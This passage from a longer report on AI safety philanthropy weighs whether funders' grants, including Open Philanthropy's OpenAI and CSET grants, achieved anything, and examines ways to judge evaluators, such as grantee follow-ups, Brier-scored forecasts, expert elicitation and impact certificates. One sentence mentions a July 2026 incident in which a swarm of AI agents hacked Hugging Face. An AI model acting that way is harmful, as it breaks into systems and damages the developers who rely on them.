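Some critics object that safety research can speed up AI development. The standard example is training models on human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped to develop and that also made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell. A group that produced such a technique would do well on every row of the table at the start of this section, with citations, admirers, companies using its work and a visible effect on real systems. But it could still have made the world more dangerous by bringing powerful AI closer.

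Training programmes raise a similar worry, because AI companies pay well for people who understand advanced models. Only one respondent to the 2024 MATS survey reported working on AI capabilities, but alumni who had moved to such work may have been less willing to reply. Safety and capabilities work also overlap, since a researcher who gets a company's model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

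A common reply is that the safety field gains far more from each recruit than the capabilities field does, because it is so small. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, dangerous systems are ten years away, and a programme adds 500 people to each side. If progress depends only on the number of researchers, the dangerous systems arrive about six months sooner, but safety researchers complete about 14,300 years of work before then instead of 10,000. On the same assumptions, a programme that trains 1,000 people does more good than harm if more than about 90 of them choose safety.

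The calculation's weak point is its assumption that researchers are interchangeable. One widely used technique might speed up AI more than 500 ordinary engineers would, while a lot of safety research may prove irrelevant. The calculation also leaves out everyone else who needs time to prepare, such as legislators. It is a decent argument for training programmes whose alumni mostly stay in safety, but it doesn't justify every project labelled safety research.

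For a particular project, an evaluator can look at who gains most from the results. FAR.AI's persuasion test mainly exposes a flaw that companies ought to fix. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to train a more persuasive model, though they think it adds little to what malicious users can already do. They also temporarily withheld the details of a powerful method for removing a model's safeguards. It is less clear who gains most from EvalEval's work. To show what their database can do, Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that let the same model act as an agent, and found that one matched the other's accuracy but was faster and cheaper. This finding is as useful to people building agents as it is to regulators who want to know what AI can do for a given sum.

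A donor can ask whether an AI company would pay for the research if no charity did. If it would, the gift mostly saves the company money.

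## How well have past recommendations turned out?

Suppose an evaluator persuaded the donor with $50,000 to give it to a think tank that promised four reports on AI accidents. To judge that advice five years later, the donor has to find out whether the think tank wrote the reports, whether they made any difference, and whether the evaluator found a better use for the money than the donor could have found alone, for example by copying a large funder. A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others. The think tank may have written four excellent reports that no official read. Or the reports may have changed a law, but a group that the evaluator turned down would have achieved more with the money.

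Most published evidence covers whether grantees did what they promised, because outsiders can look that up. Much less covers whether the work mattered, and almost none covers whether evaluators did better than a reasonable alternative.

### What became of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up what had happened to the people and projects that the fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after they were funded. Under a team led by Oliver Habryka, the fund had recently shifted from giving mainly to established organisations to making smaller, more speculative grants. Some readers harshly criticised those grants at the time.

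The sample contained 28 grants worth just under $1 million. Sempere left out five of them, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
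| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere briefly searched Google and two forums for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone. Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 (65%) met or exceeded expectations. The rate for all 23 would be 48% if the six unknown projects all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, which fits if the five excluded grants count in the total but not as successes. The unknown projects account for a larger share of the money than of the grants, because they received $48,000 each on average, compared with $30,000 for the others. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online and found that a few had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

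Sempere kept most of the verdicts private, to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. The two published verdicts show how much judgement went into the table. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine from the next two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Miles also had income from supporters, and nobody knows whether the viewers became researchers or donors. The fund also gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser reported that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, and that the centre had since supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere found the centre hard to assess without knowing Russian, relied largely on the organiser's report,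 and rated the grant as successful as expected.

Some of the verdicts are probably wrong. Sempere later estimated that the study contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones. If both significant mistakes affected whether a grant counted as a success, the correct figure could be as low as 53% or as high as 76%, rather than 65%.

In these results, applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have done much better than those who had not. This supports Founders Pledge's attention to track records, though a fund that strictly required such experience would support only people who could afford to start without pay.

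The study can't show whether the fund chose well, because it has no comparison group. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A success rate of 90% could have meant the managers were excellent, or that they had picked safe projects that would have gone ahead anyway. To tell these apart, someone would have to find out what the rejected applicants did next.

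Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a study. Repeating it would now be harder. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covered 11 months of later grants. At the grantees' request, they withheld the names of 25 recipients, who received $790,251 in total, and published no individual reports on another 13, who received $529,819. The grantees may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't find out what became of that $1.3 million by searching online.

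### An attempt to rate whole organisations

Sempere also tried to assess twelve organisations in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). For each one, Sempere listed the questions an evaluator would have to answer to estimate its impact, then answered them as well as a short investigation allowed. Sempere had hoped to produce estimates like GiveWell's, though far less certain, but did not produce a ranking or a number for any organisation. Too many questions remained open, and there was no common unit for comparing a think tank with an online forum.

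The answers relied heavily on what the organisations and their funders believed. One group, which researches how to feed people after a nuclear war, had a model giving about 95% confidence that an extra dollar did more good there than in AI safety. When Sempere put different guesses into the same model, the figure fell to about 50%. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had the most careful self-assessment, but that assessment mainly counted changes in career plans, which the charity thought made up a minority of its impact.

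Policy groups were mostly judged on their promise. A British parliamentary group concerned with future generations spent about $40,000 in 2020 on one full-time employee and acknowledged that it had not yet changed any government policy. Sempere was still optimistic about it because it cost little and was building relationships with members of parliament that a later campaign could use. That judgement may have been sound, but the same could be said of a group that never achieves anything.

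### The OpenAI grant

Large single grants leave more of a public record. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit lab less than two years old. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the main purpose was a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and share responsibility there for overseeing safety and governance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years or sooner, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than any group that worked only on reducing risk, and that someone inside OpenAI could respond to whatever happened.

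Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would be important, which was not obvious in 2017. OpenAI also gave Karnofsky the board seat it had promised. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week and Toner left. The influence that began with the grant therefore lasted at most about six years and ended before OpenAI released its most powerful models.

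People who know the field well disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI did good. Most of the arguments appear in the replies to *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy also funds, thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made. Greenblatt believed that the board seat made OpenAI easier to influence, that OpenAI put more emphasis on alignment as a result, and that $30 million was a low price for that.

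Nick Laing replied that Greenblatt had left out the grant's most important downside, which was that it might have sped up a dangerous race. Greenblatt would happily have accepted a race 0.001% faster in exchange for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Laing was very unsure, but guessed that the same gain would probably not justify a race 0.1% faster, which would bring powerful AI forward by less than four days if it was ten years away.

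The speed-up may have been about that large. Greenblatt thought the money itself had hardly mattered, but estimated that people from the effective altruism movement who went to work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. Most of them would have gone there without the grant. But if the grant's implicit endorsement of OpenAI accounts for even 1% of their effect, it brought powerful AI forward by two to eleven days, which may be more than Laing would accept. The disagreement is therefore about the size of two effects that nobody has measured, the speed-up and the extra attention OpenAI gave to safety because of the grant, and about how to weigh them against each other.

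A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had gone through communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed without the $30 million, though critics sometimes assume it might have. The commenter thought OpenAI would probably have either raised its next round of money and set up its for-profit company somewhat before 2019, or received more from its other backers. Another reader objected that AI research depends partly on luck, so more money buys more attempts at a breakthrough. This is true, but the other backers had offered up to $1 billion, so an extra $30 million would have bought few additional attempts.

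The evidence that the partnership changed OpenAI is no stronger. In July 2023 one reader of Remmelt's question took OpenAI's new promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment as a sign that the grant had worked. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. At the growth rate this reader cited, 4.2-fold a year, 20% of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work. Karnofsky had also left the board two years before the promise, so it would be hard to credit him with it.

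In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky himself accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but thought that OpenAI had set some important precedents and that taking part in its early decisions had brought benefits. The published transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict on the grant, so readers can't tell whether he considers it one of the better ones.

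In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask every year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and to review it in more depth after three years. A published answer with two or three examples would be more useful than the online debate. The commenter who talked to Karnofsky suggested that there might be legal limits on what he can disclose, and that it is generally hard to show what one board member changed.

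It is also unclear what the money would have done elsewhere. According to the blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was also more than three times the $9 million that 80,000 Hours estimates all donors gave to AI safety that year, a total that evidently excludes the grant. Critics take the grant's relative size as a sign of bad priorities, but it also means that few other groups could have used $30 million in 2017. Some of the better alternatives did not exist yet, including Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy later helped to start. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood, according to Smith. Outside researchers can evidently gain some access to OpenAI without a board seat, though helping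 after an incident does not give them a vote on the company's decisions beforehand.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for its foresight about OpenAI, but the public evidence is too weak to tell whether its grant succeeded or failed.

### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended an even larger grant, $55 million over five years, to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that American security officials were often too concerned with having better technology than their rivals, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can start an arms race, and that a respected think tank could give them better advice. Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million.

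CSET did what it had promised. When the last of these grants was made, CSET reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. It also translated Chinese policy documents and sent witnesses to Congress. Sempere read seven testimonies on CSET's list and found them thoughtful, but two of the witnesses had given other affiliations, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sempere could not tell whether any of the testimony had affected policy.

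Open Philanthropy had written that losing CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, was a major risk, and that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left to join the Biden administration in 2021, and Open Philanthropy made its $38.9 million grant that August. It may well have reconsidered and decided that CSET could manage without him. His move was also in a sense a success, because one of CSET's goals was to prepare people for important government posts.

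The US restriction on exports of advanced chips to China is the best candidate for a change that CSET helped bring about. CSET's researchers had argued before Congress that controls on chipmaking machines might work, but that controls on data and algorithms would not work well. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of both the machines and the most advanced AI chips. The claim that CSET contributed therefore passes a hoop test, as do similar claims by anyone else who had recommended such controls. CSET's *Export controls* collects press articles that cite its work, including some from Bloomberg and the *New York Times*. These articles show that journalists read CSET's reports, but an evaluator would need drafts of the rules, or officials willing to talk, to find out whether the reports changed anything.

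If CSET did contribute, donors will still disagree about whether that was good. Someone who thinks the controls give the United States more time to be careful will consider them an important success. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, was still defending them in January 2025, and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*, reported her view that lifting the ban would be a "huge victory" for China. But Open Philanthropy had founded CSET partly because officials thought too much about staying ahead of other countries, and CSET had recommended controls to Congress as a way to keep democracies in the lead. Sempere thought CSET's work on chips and immigration was positive, but noticed that it accepted the idea of an AI race with China. A donor who thinks the race is the main danger could conclude that CSET made the problem worse. Dickens,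 as described earlier, could not see any benefit.

Sempere's overall verdict on CSET was favourable, partly because Open Philanthropy was still funding it. Without that, Sempere would still have guessed that the work was valuable but would have been fairly uncertain whether it was a good bet compared with others. Relying on Open Philanthropy's judgement was a reasonable way to use limited time, because Open Philanthropy knew much more about CSET than an outsider could. But it means that Sempere's approval is not independent evidence that Open Philanthropy chose well.

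The two grants are also not independent bets. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, helped found CSET and later sat on OpenAI's board. Both grants relied on the theory that well-informed people close to power would make AI safer. If that theory is wrong, both probably failed for the same reason.

### Why a record of hits says so little

Evaluators who practise hits-based giving may answer that nobody should judge them on two grants. That is fair, but twenty grants would not be much better. Suppose one evaluator picks a major success 5% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, so that the second is twice as good. The chance that an evaluator with success rate p has no success in n grants is:

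(1 − p)ⁿ

For 20 grants, this is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 for the weaker evaluator and 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 for the better one. The table gives the chances of other results, and how confident a donor who began with even odds should be, after seeing each result, that the evaluator is the better one:

| Successes in 20 grants | Chance at a 5% rate | Chance at a 10% rate | Probability that this is the better evaluator |
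|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% | 25% |
| One | 38% | 27% | 42% |
| Two | 19% | 29% | 60% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% | 81% |

If these are the only two possible evaluators, exactly one success in 20 grants is slightly more likely to come from the weaker one, so a record with a single famous success gives a donor a small reason to prefer someone else. Only three or more successes would be fairly convincing, and the better evaluator gets that many less than a third of the time.

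A donor would need to see roughly 150 to 200 grants to tell the two apart with reasonable reliability. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820, which would be plenty if someone had judged them all, but its managers changed over the years, so the grants don't all reflect the same people's judgment. Longview Philanthropy made six grants from its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025. At that rate, it would need at least 25 years to reach 150.

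The calculation also makes the problem look easier than it is. It assumes that everyone can recognise a success, but the OpenAI grant shows otherwise. It treats all successes as equal, although supporters of hits-based giving expect the largest to be worth more than the rest combined. It leaves out grants that do harm, one of which could outweigh several successes. It also assumes that grants succeed or fail independently. A donor may learn little more from twenty grants that depend on the same political opportunity than from one.

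A bad record can still be informative. Competent grantees should do what they promised most of the time, so if an evaluator's grantees keep failing to, a donor can notice after ten grants. A donor can also easily check an evaluator's claim that a third of their grants are major successes, because if the claim were true, the chance of seeing none in 20 grants would be about 0.0003. Donors learn least from the records of evaluators who expect to be right only occasionally, as most in AI governance do.

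### What Founders Pledge's impact report can show

Even with a short record, an annual report could compare what each grant was meant to do with what it achieved. Founders Pledge's 2025 report on its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund mostly describes what the grants were meant to do. The easiest to check is a $100,000 grant to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. The money was to pay for about 14 stories and one journalist's salary for a year. A reader could count the stories and ask some officials whether they had read any. For the largest grant, $400,000 for research on how to stop a nuclear war that has already begun, Founders Pledge names the researchers and the topic but gives no findings.

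The headline figures have the same limits. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, a page on its wider programme, leads with $10.8 million in contributions, 15 grantees and 277% growth in giving. None of these figures measures whether the grants succeeded. Founders Pledge also makes one larger claim there, that its grants restarted critical conversations between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability and new technologies. A participant with no stake in the grants could confirm this and say whether the conversations would have restarted anyway.

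In most cases it was too early for results. The fund received $8.3 million in 2025, granted $1.7 million, and still had $7.5 million in December. Since it began, it had granted about a third of the money it had received. Founders Pledge wants to be able to respond quickly to a crisis, and it planned to spend most of the balance in the following quarters. But people who gave in 2025 were mainly trusting it to choose well later. About $690,000 of the year's grants went to three projects that were mainly about nuclear weapons, so the fund's record on AI is smaller than its total grants.

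The report shows how much money was left and that the rest went to identifiable groups for plausible purposes. It cannot show that the projects reduced any risk, or that Founders Pledge chose better than Longview would have. With only ten grants, even an evaluator whose grants each had a 10% chance of major success would have none 35% of the time. Donors would learn much more from a list of each grant's original aim, what the grantee had done a year later, and whether Founders Pledge would make the grant again, even if some entries had to stay anonymous.

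### Auditing the evaluators

Since so little can be learned from results, Giving What We Can looks mainly at how evaluators make decisions. Its *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) examined one of the two public funds for catastrophic risks that have since announced their closure. The work took about ten researcher-days, much of it spent on planning and correspondence. That is half the time Founders Pledge spends on one charity it ends up recommending.

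Longview gave the auditors nearly complete reasoning for several of the fund's grants, but for the rest they saw only what Longview had told donors. They also saw six grants or investigations from Longview's other work. The other work mattered because many of the fund's grants went to projects that someone else, such as one of Longview's private clients, would otherwise have supported.

Townsend examined one of the fund's grants closely. Longview had consulted two highly qualified advisers, planned the follow-up and made part of the money depend on first-year results. Townsend found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but did not know the technical field and had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the main premises. An older grant from outside the fund was a better test, because Townsend knew the grantee and could look up what it had done since. The grantee had performed at or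 above the level Longview expected. This is only one grant, but it is one of the few in this field for which someone independent has compared an evaluator's expectations with the results.

The auditors learned much less about what Longview turns down, because they saw only one case in which it thoroughly considered a grant and then did not make it. This is a serious gap, since rejections are the main way to tell a good evaluator from a generous one. Ten more rejected proposals might have shown whether Longview turns down weak ideas or just unfamiliar ones.

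Giving What We Can was also auditing a fund it had started in 2022. It had asked Longview to manage the fund and had written the fund's public reports, and the two projects belonged to the same legal entity. It disclosed all of this and gave up its role in the fund's communications partway through the audit. It also criticised its own reports for leaving out the arguments against grants that Longview had considered in private. This candour is reassuring, but an auditor with no connection to the fund would have been better.

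Giving What We Can examined the Long-Term Future Fund in the same round. It found that the fund had good applicants, a sound basic process for choosing among them and a lot of room for more funding. But the fund had been slow to answer applicants and had recorded too little of its reasoning, mainly because the number of applications had grown faster than its staff. Townsend thought Longview's process had less room for improvement, but did not conclude that Longview's grants were better. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that nobody else would fund, which might easily outweigh its incomplete records.

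Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar, so it recommended both and split the money in its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. An equal split is sensible when it is unclear which fund is better, but it does not show that the two were equally good.

Giving What We Can also set a lower standard for a recommendation than it had first planned. It had intended to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim this, so it instead asked, roughly, whether any other evaluator it had examined was clearly better. It had examined two evaluators in catastrophic risks, and both passed.

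Evaluators in other cause areas have had a harder time passing these audits. In 2023 Giving What We Can declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators, but it recommended one of that group's funds a year later, after improvements. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* reports that Giving What We Can also declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund, because some of the fund's calculations contained errors and poorly justified guesses, and the senior researcher who managed it had just left. Giving What We Can still thought the fund might be as good as GiveWell's. It could reach this verdict because Founders Pledge had calculated how its health grants compared with cash transfers. In AI governance there is usually no such calculation to check.

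The 2024 round covered no evaluators of catastrophic risks. In 2023, Giving What We Can hoped to examine Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund within a year, but had not done so by autumn 2026. The donor with $50,000 therefore can't assume that the fund passed or failed an audit.

The closures have also made the old audits much less useful. Giving What We Can does not think its verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund applies to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team and scope. It will still send the two closing funds the money it received before October 2026, because both plan a last round of grants. It will examine evaluators in early 2027, and if none is good enough, its own researchers will choose where the money goes, with advice from experts. The Transformative AI Fund will have made grants for only a few months by then, so an auditor can examine how it chose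 them but will learn very little about what they achieved.

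## Can forecasts stand in for results that take years?

Donors may wait many years to learn whether a grant reduced the risk from AI, and they may never learn. They can find out much sooner whether an evaluator is good at predicting what grantees will do. When recommending a grant, the evaluator writes down several possible events, with a deadline and a probability for each. After each deadline, someone records whether the event happened. An evaluator who makes five predictions about each of 20 grants has 100 results to learn from, while the same grants might include only one major success, or none.

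Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began recording such predictions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff enter them in an optional section of the grant recommendation. Numbers also make a recommendation clearer, since one colleague may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

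Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability the evaluator gave to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who is certain and right every time scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an evaluator recommends the think tank and makes three predictions:

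| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The think tank publishes four reports on AI accidents within a year | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| A legislator introduces a bill with its reporting clause within 18 months | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The clause becomes law within three years | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The score is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14, and nearly all of it comes from the bill that nobody introduced. An evaluator who believes the bill has a 60% chance should expect a worse score from exaggerating, because the expected squared error is 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.33 for saying 90%.

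### How accurate were Open Philanthropy's predictions?

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants in all the causes it funded. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that 1,345 of them had come due and that staff had marked 743 as true or false. Those 743 had a Brier score of 0.217, only a little better than predicting 50% every time. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, scored 0.21, though on very different questions.

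The staff's calibration was fairly good. Events to which they gave a probability below 10% happened 12% of the time, and events to which they gave more than 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. Their weakness was in telling the grantees that would reach a milestone from those that wouldn't, an ability that forecasters call resolution. An evaluator who says 50% about everything, when half of the events happen, is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. The score of 0.217 breaks down as follows:

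0.250 (always saying 50%) + 0.004 (imperfect calibration) − 0.037 (resolution) = 0.217

With perfect resolution, the last figure would have been 0.250. So the staff judged their own uncertainty well but had little idea which predictions would come true. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can learn calibration by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while resolution takes research, and staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes. A quarter of the funder's focus areas scored no better than 0.25, so the overall result may not hold for AI.

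Predictions about the more distant future were about as accurate as the others, but few were long-range. Of all the predictions, 49% were for two years ahead or less and only 13% were for four years or more. Staff also chose what to predict, and Prieto suspects that they avoided distant events that seemed too hard. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone can predict what effects an AI law will have in 2040. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and could learn little from it, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to score.

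The biggest weakness is that the person who made a prediction usually also judged it, because the grant's investigator is the one who talks to the grantee. If an investigator gave an event a 70% chance and later counted an ambiguous failure as a success, the squared error would fall from 0.49 to 0.09. The staff beat the score for always saying 50% by 0.033 on average, and 61 such verdicts, one in every twelve, would account for the whole difference. Nobody has shown that this happened, and a colleague with no stake in the grants could check by rescoring a sample. Another 602 predictions had come due without a true or false verdict, many of them because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. These predictions might have been more or less accurate than the rest.

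GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) gives newer figures, for global health. GiveWell's researchers made 660 predictions about grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results when they reviewed them. The predictions showed the same tendency towards overconfidence. Unlikely events happened somewhat more often than the researchers expected (25% of the time when the average prediction was 17%), and likely events somewhat less often. The researchers and their grantees were also too optimistic about how long things would take. In January 2022, for example, the researchers gave a 60% chance that a water programme would reach a certain level of cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but by then they had too little new data to update the estimate. A think tank whose plans depend on a legislature's timetable will probably run late even more often.

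Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still make predictions about their grants, although in March 2026 it closed the fund that supported forecasting elsewhere. Its latest published accuracy figures are from 2022, before most of its spending on AI. AI donors would learn much more from the predictions made since then, especially if someone else scored them.

### When the milestone is the wrong target

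A good Brier score shows that an evaluator can predict events, but not that the events matter. Open Philanthropy's published examples include a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by 2018, which could have happened without the grantee achieving anything. Other examples are closer to judgments of value, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years, or an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. These can be scored too, but a renewal may only show that the funder hasn't changed its mind.

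Scoring forecasts also gives evaluators a reason to choose events that are easy to predict. If a perfectly calibrated evaluator gives an event probability p, the expected squared error is p × (1 − p). That is about 0.05 for a 95% prediction that a think tank will publish its reports, and 0.21 for a 30% prediction that a law will pass. An evaluator who predicts only publications will therefore look more than four times as accurate as an equally skilled colleague who predicts laws. Donors can compare two evaluators' scores only if both answered the same questions.

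Grantees have a similar incentive. If the think tank knows that its next grant depends on meeting its targets, it will promise four reports, which it controls, rather than a change in the law. It may then finish the fourth report when its staff should have been helping a senator rewrite a bill. A funder can reduce this problem by keeping some predictions private and by not cutting a group's funding for missing a target with good reason.

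After each grant, Longview asks whether it met expectations and whether it made the world better. The answers can easily differ, since the think tank might publish all four reports on time without anyone in government reading them, or publish only two because its researchers were busy persuading a legislator not to weaken an existing rule. A funder that looked only at milestones would prefer the four unread reports. Longview's staff also ask whether the grant has changed their view of that type of work. If officials ignore excellent reports from a well-connected group, Longview might expect less from other think tanks' reports.

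However, the people who recommended the grant also judge whether it made the world better, and much of what they know comes from the grantee. An evaluator could make this judgment more neutral by predicting what an outsider will find. For example, it could give a 30% chance that, two years later, at least two of five named legislative aides will tell an independent interviewer about a decision that the grantee's reports changed. The grantee can't meet that target just by writing more reports. Even if the target is met, the decision may not have made AI any safer.

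### Do informed people agree on which grants mattered?

If knowledgeable people could agree on the value of past grants, evaluators could use their judgements as results. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) tested for such agreement on nine grants of $100,000 or more. They included $429,770 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, $400,000 for seminars on AI policy at the Wilson Center in Washington, and over $1.1 million for a class of research fellows. The six participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted and who knew something about AI safety. They estimated how much more valuable one grant had turned out to be than another, counting only effects that would not have happened without the grant.

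Each participant was meant to use two methods, though one participant used only the first. In the first, they compared pairs of grants by entering ranges such as "1 to 10 times as valuable", and software turned these answers into a set of values. In the second, they built a tree in which they compared similar grants with one another, and the leading grant in each group with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates. The whole process took each participant two to three hours.

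The two methods often led the same person to give ranges for the same grant that did not overlap, although each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For the Oxford grant, this happened to two of the five people who used both methods. If the way of asking can change an answer that much, donors should be careful with any single figure from an expert, even a very knowledgeable one.

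Many participants gave one grant most of the total value and considered several others nearly worthless. One participant initially assigned 71% of the nine grants' value to the Oxford research, 3.3 times as much as to the next best grant. Participants also disagreed about how harmful a grant could be.

After the discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped, but this is a weak form of agreement. On a scale where the nine grants' values add up to about 100, three participants' ranges for the top grant were 48 to 90, −16 to 54, and 0.1 to 1,000. The last would overlap with almost any other range. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, because people may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. They had also all received a briefing that contained some of Sempere's opinions. To find out whether the discussion helped, a separate group would have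 to estimate the same grants independently.

Sempere recommends spelling out the path to impact for important decisions, and gave a quick example for the Oxford group. It assumes a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that Google DeepMind would build it, and that the group's influence would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere gives 0.08, apparently by also multiplying by the initial 50%, and got 0.52 after replacing the single numbers with ranges. Writing out the steps lets a reader find such a slip, which isn't possible when a participant simply feels that one grant was three times as valuable as another.

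A later, larger exercise had trouble with definitions. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how 50 people with experience in AI alignment valued various goods relative to one extra technical researcher. The median respondent considered a researcher equal in value to $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. Improving US AI policy by five percentage points was valued at about $8 million, which one reader found absurdly low given the US government's power over the leading AI companies. Another replied that the survey defined "5%" so loosely that almost any clarification would change the answer.

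The main attraction of Sempere's method is its speed. The experiment covered nine grants in 20 to 40 hours, and Sempere estimated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could cover every grant in effective altruism each year. Evaluators could use the method to find the grants that people disagree about most and then study those properly.

### Paying after the results

Retroactive funding avoids some of the forecasting by rewarding work after it has succeeded. To fund the work until then, supporters have proposed impact certificates, which resemble shares in a project. Suppose the think tank needs $50,000 for its reports and sells the whole certificate to an investor for that amount. A foundation has promised to buy certificates later at whatever it then thinks the work is worth. If the investor sees a 25% chance that the foundation will pay $300,000 and a 75% chance that it will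 pay nothing, the certificate is worth $75,000 on average, so the investor should buy it. The investor takes the risk and profits from predicting well, and the foundation has to judge only finished work.

For AI governance, the foundation still has to solve the hardest problem, deciding whether the reports changed anything. The investor may also have to wait ten years to be paid. And an investor can lose only the $50,000, however much damage a project does. Suppose the think tank's campaign had a 25% chance of causing a backlash that did $400,000 of harm. The campaign would then leave the world $25,000 worse off on average, but the investor would still be glad to fund it unless the foundation paid less for all work that could have gone badly.

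The first trial of this kind on Manifund was about forecasting, not AI safety. In 2023, investors spent $33,220 on 18 small projects, and five judges valued the results six months later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, the judges' median valuations gave investors a profit on only one project, a university course in rationality. An investor had paid $300 for it, and the judges offered $7,500. The organisers then raised the offers for two other projects, so three of the 18 made money. The judges valued the 18 projects at between $21,125 and $31,125 in total, less than they had cost.

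The investors' choices were not obviously better than a grantmaker's. They put the most money, $8,000, into a project that the judges hadn't much wanted, and nobody invested in a news site that the judges later valued at $6,000. One ambitious project was still unfinished when the six months were up, so the judges, who were supposed to reward results, had to forecast them instead. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000.

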